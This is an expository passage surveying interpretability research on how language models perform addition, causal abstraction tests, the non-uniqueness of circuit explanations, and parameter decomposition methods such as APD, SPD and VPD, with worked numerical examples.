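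In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for size with several circles. They propose that the models use a version of the clock algorithm to turn the helix positions of *a* and *b* into the position of *a* + *b*.

These accounts may partly describe the same neurons. To compute 26 + 38, a model could add the last digits on a circle with ten positions. The angles for 6 and 8 are 216° and 288°, and their sum is a full turn plus 144°, the angle for 4. A neuron that responds to this angle also implements the heuristic "the answer ends in 4". Together with a neuron that responds to answers between 60 and 69, it leaves 64 as the only possible answer.

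But the accounts lead to different predictions. If the model adds by rotation, moving the representation of 26 one step along the helix should increase the answer by one, and the same should work for other sums. If it uses many separate heuristics, such a change could work for some sums and fail for others, and removing one heuristic should mainly cause errors in the sums it applies to.

Overlapping heuristics also resemble the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, since each heuristic leaves a set of possible answers and the correct answer is in every set. If we allowed any set of answers, not just answers close together on a circle, the bag of heuristics and the clock would count as one algorithm. But that description would be too general to predict how many frequencies a network needs or how its neurons respond.

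### Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

The main formal test for whether a network implements an algorithm is causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops its theory for interpretability. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and propose a mapping from the network's activations to these variables. The network implements the algorithm if changing the activations has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

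τ(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>).

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is a change to the network. The mapping τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates *i* into a change to the algorithm. We should get the same result whether we change the network and then translate its state, or translate the change and apply it to the algorithm.

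The example algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then checks whether those two results agree. In a network that matches this algorithm, one hidden neuron is active when the first input is larger than the second, and another when it is smaller. The two neurons have equal activations only if the inputs are equal, so together they represent the result of the first check.

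To test this, we can copy the activations of these two neurons from one run into another. Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 0. The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the algorithm returns 0. If we copy in the two activations from a run whose first pair is 1, 0, both equality checks fail. Their results agree, so the output should change to 1. The share of such swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts is called interchange intervention accuracy.

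The result depends on which mappings we allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a second algorithm that checks the first pair, separately computes the final answer from all four inputs, and copies that answer to the output. It never checks the last pair separately, but that pair would pass the check exactly when the result of the first check matches the final answer. If we count this match as a variable, the second algorithm becomes the first.

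### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such criteria identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit.

The researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 535.8 valid ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for activations that matched their variables. Both algorithms passed the causal test perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings to activations.

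The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. This suggests that part of the problem comes from spare capacity. A language model that has to do many things with the same weights might have less spare capacity.

The totals overstate the disagreement about algorithms, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. A difference in location may not matter in a network with interchangeable neurons. But two different algorithms also passed the same test, which is harder to dismiss.

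There is some evidence of similar problems in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites an experiment in which several small but quite different circuits reproduced a language model's behaviour on the same task. One was extremely small, yet none of its connections was indispensable.

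### When the mapping does the work

Méloux and colleagues found too many explanations even when the mappings were fairly simple. More flexible mappings can make causal abstraction meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if mappings can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it.

The proof assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, that each input produces different activations in every layer, and that for any output, each layer has some pattern of activations that produces it. The network also needs enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, a complicated mapping can carry out the algorithm itself, whether or not the network does. It recovers the input from the activations, computes what the algorithm would do, and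 finds activations that produce the required output.

Sutter and colleagues also found this in experiments. They trained flexible mappings between language models and a simple algorithm for the indirect object task. The mappings reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. They failed on test sentences with names absent from their training data, so they had apparently memorised the names.

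### Restricting the mappings

The most direct reply is to restrict the mappings. Many researchers allow only linear ones, which match each variable to particular directions in the activations. In the indirect object experiment, the accuracy of linear mappings roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. But a model may represent some information in a way that linear mappings cannot capture, and researchers have no agreed way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

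Linear mappings can also produce false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of a model that correctly writes "The man next to the counter is". Suppose one direction in its activations distinguishes men from women, and an unrelated direction controls whether it writes "is" or "are". A mapping can combine the two into one variable. Swapping that variable between sentences about a man and a woman then changes the verb, as if the model used gender to choose it.

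They found such false features in pretrained language models, both for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition. Their mappings were linear but slightly more flexible than the rotations researchers often use. Successful interventions alone are therefore weak evidence for a particular account of how a model adds, though this doesn't show that the helix is a false feature.

It also helps to test mappings on new inputs, and Geiger and colleagues likewise connect the choice of mappings to generalisation and prediction. Such tests would have exposed the mappings that memorised names, but they might miss a false feature like the one for gender, because the two directions could behave consistently across many new sentences.

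We could also prefer the simplest explanation, for example the one with the shortest description. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes two equally small explanations that a symmetry of the model swaps, so no rule that respects the symmetry can choose between them. Showing that an explanation is minimal is also hard. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers can show that a circuit of a given size works by finding one, but have to rule out every smaller circuit to show that it is minimal.

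### Asking only for prediction and control

Another reply is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

This still doesn't settle how many mechanisms to list. If two explanations make the same predictions, we can treat them as two descriptions of one mechanism. If their predictions differ, we have to decide which ones matter. All 85 XOR circuits predict the intact network's answers perfectly, so we can't use those answers to choose between them. The circuits could still make different predictions about which neurons we can remove without damaging the network, and researchers can test this by removing those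 neurons.

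## Splitting a language model's weights into parts

A circuit that works by itself leaves the rest of the network's weights unexplained, whereas parameter decomposition has to account for all the weights. It splits them into parts that add up to the original network, and treats each part as a candidate mechanism. This applies the criterion of shared parameters, but the method sets the boundaries between parts according to present use. Its developers argue that the number of parts doesn't depend on how many the researchers allow.

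### Parts that add up to the network

If we write all of a network's weights in one long list, they form a vector θ. Braun and colleagues proposed writing this vector as a sum of parameter components,

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*<sub>*C*</sub>.

Each component has an entry for every weight, so it can span several layers. For example, if all the weights in the four-weight network equal 1, θ is (1, 1, 1, 1). We could split it into (1, 1, 1, 0), which handles *x*₁ and *x*₂, and (0, 0, 0, 1), which handles *x*₃. But two copies of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) also add up to θ, so requiring the components to sum to θ is not enough to identify mechanisms.

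Braun and colleagues therefore also required that each input need as few components as possible and that each component be simple, meaning that it spans few layers and its matrices have low rank. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input. It then runs the network with only the *k* most important components and trains them to reproduce the original network's output.

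One small test network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron has to contribute to several functions. APD found a component for each function.

Braun and colleagues also argued that the method can't suffer from feature splitting. Suppose a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A dictionary can describe this layer with an ever-growing number of narrow features, because nothing limits how many it contains. Parameter components have to add up to the matrix, so extra components can't simply repeat what others already do. Braun and colleagues suggested defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism specifically for that combination.

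APD still requires researchers to choose *k*, and this choice can change the result. In the network with 100 functions, APD split the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output into about 100 components. Using a method they developed in 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the whole matrix was one component, because nearly every input needed all of it. They think APD was wrong because *k* was badly chosen. So requiring the components to add up to the weights did not determine how many there were.

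### Removing parts at random

The 2025 method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix *W* separately:

*W* ≈ Σ_*c* *U*<sub>*c*</sub>*V*<sub>*c*</sub>ᵀ.

Each term is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It measures how strongly the incoming activations point in one direction, *V*<sub>*c*</sub>, and writes a proportional amount in another direction, *U*<sub>*c*</sub>. Subcomponents take much less memory than APD's components, which are each as large as the network. Researchers can later combine subcomponents from different matrices into full parameter components.

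SPD replaces *k* with a second network that predicts the causal importance of each subcomponent on each input, a number *g* from 0 (the subcomponent can be removed) to 1 (it must be kept in full). During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1 and penalises any change in the output. Another penalty pushes every *g* towards 0, so a subcomponent should keep a high importance only if removing it changes the output.

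Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether SPD splits mechanisms in a network that compresses five features into two dimensions, multiplies the result by an identity matrix, and expands it again. They allowed 20 subcomponents, but SPD used only five for the features and two for the identity matrix. A two-dimensional identity matrix is the sum of at least two rank-one matrices, so SPD split it no more than necessary. APD failed on this network.

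The result still depended on the strength of the importance penalty. In the network with 100 functions, a weak penalty gave several subcomponents for one function, while a strong one split the output matrix into roughly 100 pieces instead of the 50 that its rank requires. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported that most of this splitting disappeared when they stopped the method from multiplying subcomponents by negative numbers, so a flaw in the training procedure probably caused it.

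### Four demands

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first to split a full language model in this way. Bushnaq and colleagues want the components to meet four demands:

- **Parameter-faithful:** the components add up to the network's weights.
- **Minimal:** each input needs as few components as possible.
- **Mechanistically faithful:** any set of components that includes all the important ones gives the original output.
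- **Simple:** each component contains as little computational machinery as possible.

VPD meets the parameter-faithfulness requirement exactly by keeping the difference between each matrix and the sum of its subcomponents as a remainder. Training keeps this remainder small, and the method treats it as unimportant on every input.

Mechanistic faithfulness is stricter than requiring the network to work when all the unimportant parts are removed. In the four-weight network, we could split *a* = 1 into three pieces with values 1, 1 and −1. Suppose we call one positive piece important only for *x*₁, the other important only for *x*₂, and the negative piece unimportant for both. For each input, removing all the unimportant pieces at once leaves one positive piece, so the output is correct. We seem to have found two specialised mechanisms, although the network uses a single weight for both inputs.

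If *x*₁ is on and we remove only the negative piece, the two positive pieces add up to 2, so the output is 2 instead of 1. If we remove only the piece for *x*₂, with *x*₁ still on, the remaining pieces cancel and the output is 0. The split therefore fails if we must be able to remove unimportant pieces in any combination.

Without this demand, a decomposition could be a lookup table, with a separate component for every training text, chosen only to reproduce the right output on that text. The demand also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

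There are far too many combinations to test them all, so VPD samples them. It multiplies each subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* lies between 0 and 1. An important subcomponent, with *g* = 1, always stays intact, while one with *g* = 0 can keep any fraction *r*. Some values of *r* are random, as in SPD. An optimiser called the adversary chooses others to make the output as wrong as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversary because random removal rarely finds the worst combinations. Without adversarial training, some combinations gave outputs worse than random.

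These demands also avoid the scaling problem of gradient similarity. If we double *a* and halve *b* and *c* in the four-weight network, removing half of *a* still halves the outputs for *x*₁ and *x*₂, so the same parts remain important on the same inputs.

### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-weight language model they had trained on part of the Pile. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD used 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents available. On average, each position in a text needed 205 of these 9,972, or about 2 percent.

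The original model's loss was 2.71, and it rose to 2.72 when the remainders were removed and all subcomponents were kept. Keeping only the important subcomponents raised it to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The important subcomponents therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour but lose many of the improvements from later training.

The decomposition splits attention into parts that can span several heads, rather than into individual heads, the usual units. Each head matches a query from the current position with keys from earlier ones. One head in the model's second layer places about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing this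 query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other had no distinguishable effect.

The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This directs attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads. So two attention behaviours overlap, in the sense used for skills, because they share one part and each also has a part of its own. Counting heads would not have revealed this, because each behaviour involves several heads and one head takes part in both.

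A third query subcomponent responds strongly to most verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually affects the model's output only after words such as "it" or "there", when a matching key subcomponent is also active. Whether it is in use on "she is" depends on whether "in use" means that it responds to the input or that removing it would change the output. VPD's counts use causal importance, which corresponds to the second meaning.

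### A count that did not grow

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, from about 19,000 to 156,000. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which are dictionaries of features that imitate the MLP blocks. When they increased the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 32,000, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion.

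This is the strongest evidence so far that a task-agnostic method can arrive at a number of parts without being given one. Spectral clustering always returns the requested number of clusters, but VPD left most of its capacity unused, with no noticeable change in how well it reconstructed the model.

The main decomposition, with its 9,972 subcomponents, is one of these four runs. Its two counts differ because they define "in use" differently. The higher count includes every subcomponent whose average importance exceeds one in a million, while the lower one includes only those active at least once per million tokens. The same set of parts can therefore appear to contain over 40 percent more mechanisms under the first cutoff. Bushnaq and colleagues say that very small, meaningless activations make it hard to choose a cutoff based on how often a part is active. They prefer average importance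 because it usually drops sharply between used and unused parts. Still, choosing which rare parts to count is a smaller decision than setting the number of clusters in advance.

The paper also compares directions across decompositions of different sizes. Of the features in the smaller transcoder, 57 percent had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests splitting. Only 2.7 percent of the subcomponents from the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the constant count, because a match required a cosine above 0.5 and many VPD subcomponents don't have even one match that close, let alone two, between runs of the same size.

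### Eight parts or sixty-four

The constant count shows that capacity does not determine how finely the weights are split, but other settings can. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 circuits, only one of which is active at a time. Each circuit's matrix has rank one. The circuits form eight groups of eight, and those in a group share the same starting or target neurons.

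Suppose the eight circuits in a group read from different directions, *V*₁ to *V*₈, but write in the same direction, *U*. Their sum is

*UV*₁ᵀ + *UV*₂ᵀ + … + *UV*₈ᵀ = *U*(*V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + *V*₈)ᵀ,

which also has rank one. A method that requires only rank-one parts can therefore treat the whole group as one subcomponent. That gives eight parts instead of 64, and they still add up to the weights. Each input needs exactly one part under either division, so the importance penalty has no preference between them.

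This is the kind of "cat or car" part that Braun and colleagues hoped to exclude, since the network needs it whenever it needs any of eight circuits. Something similar seems to happen in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed subcomponents that took part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed along *V* and the other when they pointed the opposite way.

To separate such circuits, they added a penalty on how often the network needs each part. If every importance is 0 or 1, and the network needs part *c* at *s*<sub>*c*</sub> positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to

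Σ_*c* *s*<sub>*c*</sub> log₂(1 + *s*<sub>*c*</sub>).

If each of the 64 circuits is active 100 times in a batch of 6,400 positions, a network split into eight parts needs each part 800 times, and the penalty per position is log₂(801), or about 9.65. With 64 parts, the network needs each part 100 times, and the penalty is log₂(101), or about 6.66, so the 64-part split now has the lower penalty.

Sixty-four seems the better answer, because the circuits do different things. But someone had to decide to penalise frequent use of a part, and how heavily. In the main decomposition, the frequency penalty has half the weight of the importance penalty. According to the paper's advice on settings, a weaker frequency penalty tends to give fewer subcomponents, each doing several unrelated things. So the constant count doesn't show that other penalties would also give 6,500 to 7,000.

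The rank-one rule, by contrast, can split one mechanism into several subcomponents. A single step that rotates activations in two dimensions has a matrix of rank two, so it always needs at least two subcomponents. The output matrix in the network with 100 functions needed 50 subcomponents, although nearly every input used all of them together. Counting subcomponents can therefore merge mechanisms that share a direction and split a mechanism that uses several directions.

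### How much removal the parts survive

VPD's main argument against splitting depends on being able to remove unimportant parts in any combination. The decomposed language model only partly passes this test. Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary search for harmful combinations in more and more steps and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original:

| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the original model |
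|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so by 160 steps, removing supposedly unimportant parts makes the predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

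Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD could do better, but they don't think a decomposition should have to survive every attack. Suppose a network has 1,000 inactive circuits, and each changes the output by either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3 in size. An adversary that removes every negative contribution leaves about 500 positive ones, which add up to about 5. This would make the inactive circuits look important, although the network hardly uses them. The test makes such attacks harder by requiring the adversary to use the same combination for a whole batch of texts.

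The researchers admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which removals someone might want to make, to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, and requiring the parts to be robust to those. This is a reasonable standard for editing a model, but it makes the test of whether a part is unimportant depend partly on what people plan to do with the model, which task-agnostic methods were supposed to avoid.

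### Merging parts by description length

Subcomponents belong to single matrices, so researchers have to group them to find mechanisms that span several. Bushnaq and colleagues do this with the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest description of the data. If there are *k* groups, the cost of a grouping is

Σ_*i* *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(log₂ *k* + α*r*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of positions that need at least one member of group *i*, and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of subcomponents in the group. The two terms correspond to two kinds of reader. The first already has the full list of groups and only needs to know which ones a prediction uses, and naming one of *k* groups takes log₂ *k* bits. The second has to understand a single prediction from scratch and needs the contents of each group, so larger groups take longer to describe. The number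 α sets how much weight the second reader gets.

We can work this out for the four-weight network if we treat each weight as a subcomponent and turn on each input once. The network needs *a* twice and *b*, *c* and *d* once each. With four separate groups, log₂ 4 is 2, and the cost is

2(2 + α) + 3(2 + α) = 10 + 5α.

Now merge *a* and *b*. The network needs this group for both *x*₁ and *x*₂, and it contains two subcomponents. With three groups, log₂ 3 is about 1.58, so the cost is

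2(1.58 + 2α) + 2(1.58 + α) ≈ 6.34 + 6α.

The merge saves 3.66 bits for the reader with the list and adds α for the reader without it. It therefore lowers the cost if α is below 3.66. Continuing in this way gives four different answers:

| Cheapest grouping | Cost | Range of α |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*}, {*b*}, {*c*}, {*d*} | 10 + 5α | Above 3.66 |
| {*a*, *b*}, {*c*}, {*d*} | 6.34 + 6α | 3.34 to 3.66 |
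| {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*d*} | 3 + 7α | 0.6 to 3.34 |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} | 12α | Below 0.6 |

The network can have one to four mechanisms, depending on α. It has two across the widest range of α apart from the open-ended range at the top, but that width is no reason to choose an α within the range. In the row with three groups, *a* could merge with *c* just as well as with *b*, so even fixing the number of groups doesn't determine which weights belong together.

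For a large model, α works much like a similarity threshold. Suppose a model needs two subcomponents equally often, and when it needs one, it also needs the other with probability *q*. If *k* is large, merging them lowers the cost when

α < *q*/(1 − *q*) · (log₂ *k*)/2.

With 9,972 subcomponents and α set to 1, the pair merges if *q* is above about 0.13. If α is 20, *q* must be above about 0.75.

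The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges one pair at a time, usually one of the pairs that gives the lowest value of the objective being minimised. It continues until everything is in one group, then returns to the grouping it had when merging stopped lowering that value. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the merged components because they found most subcomponents interpretable without merging. So the figures of 9,972 and 6,500 to 7,000 are counts of rank-one subcomponents, and the researchers give no comparable count of full mechanisms.

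The algorithm also considers only parts that the model needs at the same position in a text. A query subcomponent and a key subcomponent can work together from different positions, as when "is" attends back to "it". The algorithm could leave them in separate groups, even though neither does much without the other.

### A short description of what?

Description length also motivated the penalty on frequent use. If a part is slightly inaccurate, the error increases the divergence each time the network uses the part. Suppose an error of size δ adds an amount proportional to δⁿ each time, and the network uses the part *s* times. To keep the total increase below a fixed limit, δ has to shrink in proportion to *s*^(−1/*n*), which requires about (log₂ *s*)/*n* more bits to store each number in the part. A part that the network uses often therefore takes more bits to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues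 say, however, that they chose the form of the penalty largely by trying different options.

They also point out that VPD minimises the length of a description of the weights a prediction uses, but the goal is a short description of the computation, including how parts interact at the neurons. Two parts may take the same number of bits to write down even if one interacts with other parts in a much more complicated way. The researchers say they have no general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

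This weakens the argument that parts meeting the four demands are the network's mechanisms. We can measure how well the parts add up to the weights and how few of them a prediction needs. Simplicity is supposed to keep a part from combining several mechanisms, but VPD measures it only by rank and frequency.

### Whether another run finds the same parts

If a network had one correct list of parts, we might expect repeated decompositions to find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with several random seeds, found each subcomponent's closest match in another run, and averaged the cosines. The average was 0.48 for the directions subcomponents write to and 0.52 for the directions they read from, compared with about 0.13 for both before training.

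The cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their two pairs of directions, so agreement on whole subcomponents was lower, at 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, agreed much more closely on the directions they learn, averaging 0.81. Those trained to reproduce the whole model's output, which is closer to how VPD works, averaged only 0.44.

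Some disagreement between divisions is harmless, because the same matrix can be split into the same number of parts in different ways. For example, a two-dimensional identity matrix is the sum of a part for the horizontal direction and a part for the vertical one, but it is also the sum of parts for the two diagonals. The cosine between a part from one division and a part from the other is only 0.5. This may not explain all the disagreement, because grouping subcomponents into larger components should then restore most of the agreement. Agreement between the merged components was still only 0.32, although a poor choice of α may have contributed.

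Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that networks may have many equally good decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms. That would fit the results, but the constant count could then be a stable property of the network and the penalties even if no particular list of parts is stable.

### Decomposing gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) apply the same idea to gradients in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. Their method, L3D, computes how changing each weight would move the model's output on one example towards or away from its output on another, randomly chosen example. It then looks for a set of directions in weight space such that a few of them can approximately reconstruct each of these gradients. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes this as the main difference from APD, whose components have to reconstruct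 the weights themselves.

Like gradient clustering, L3D treats similar gradients as evidence of a shared mechanism, but it can use several directions for one prediction. Its directions do not have to add up to the weights. Because it uses ordinary gradients, rescaling the weights could change which directions it finds.

In one test, a network had 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in a group were always active together. L3D could use up to eight directions, but it found one for each group and left two unused. An equally correct description is that the network handles 30 inputs separately, since each input makes its own contribution to the output. There was no basis in the data for separating the inputs within a group. The same difficulty arises with *x*₂ and *x*₃ in the four-weight network, which look like one mechanism if they never occur apart.

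Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 directions. One direction mattered most for predicting "you" after "Thank", and another for predicting "a" after "Once upon". The directions missed 40 percent of the gradients by the paper's measure, and the researchers call the number and rank of the directions "relatively arbitrary". They also ask whether a circuit that every output depends on should count as one of the parts. L3D looks for directions that matter on some inputs and not others, so it could overlook such a circuit. VPD can include widely needed parts, such as the query subcomponent for recent tokens, which the model needs at almost 97 percent of positions.

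### Starting from chosen texts

Splitting a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, split only the parts the model uses on chosen texts. They put everything else into a catch-all component for each matrix. During training, they also run the model on ordinary text with the catch-all components in place, which discourages parts that work on the chosen texts but interfere with the model elsewhere.

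The method is partly task-agnostic. Researchers choose the inputs, as they do when they study a behaviour, but they don't have to say what the model is doing with them or how to measure success.

Vigouroux and Sharkey used the four-layer model that VPD had decomposed, which completes the Python lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with "np" and "pd". They decomposed it on both lines together and found 77 subcomponents, then decomposed it on each line separately and looked for the same subcomponents. Of the 77, 18 matched subcomponents found only for numpy, 19 matched ones found only for pandas, and 32 seemed to serve both. The other eight had no strong match, so the joint decomposition was not simply the two separate lists combined. Two runs with different seeds agreed more closely than the full decompositions had.

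A broader test used CSS, a language for describing how web pages look. The method found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by at least 2 on other languages. One subcomponent responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. This suggests that the model handles indentation partly with different subcomponents in different languages, though a person listing the model's skills might have included indentation as a single entry.

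That conclusion needs some caution because a targeted part describes only what the weights do to activations from the chosen texts. Vigouroux and Sharkey say it is not identical to a part from the full decomposition. A part that looks specific to CSS could be a piece of a broader one, although its lack of effect on Python is evidence against this. The method might also miss duplicate mechanisms, because a few could be enough to reproduce the output while the rest go into the catch-all component.

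Their most convincing experiment changed what the parts do. In a 12-layer model, they took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one part specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the directions in which the parts write. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training had not optimised the parts for this swap, so its success is good evidence that they correspond to real steps in the model's computation. But the completions are short memorised sequences, which are probably easier to isolate than most skills.

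A swap can succeed even if the parts are not the smallest possible units or the only correct ones. Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing causal importance, which is mostly close to 0 or 1, with a scale that shows how much accuracy we would lose by leaving a part out. Researchers could then describe the same prediction with a few parts or with many. That would make a decomposition more useful, but they would again have to choose the level of detail.
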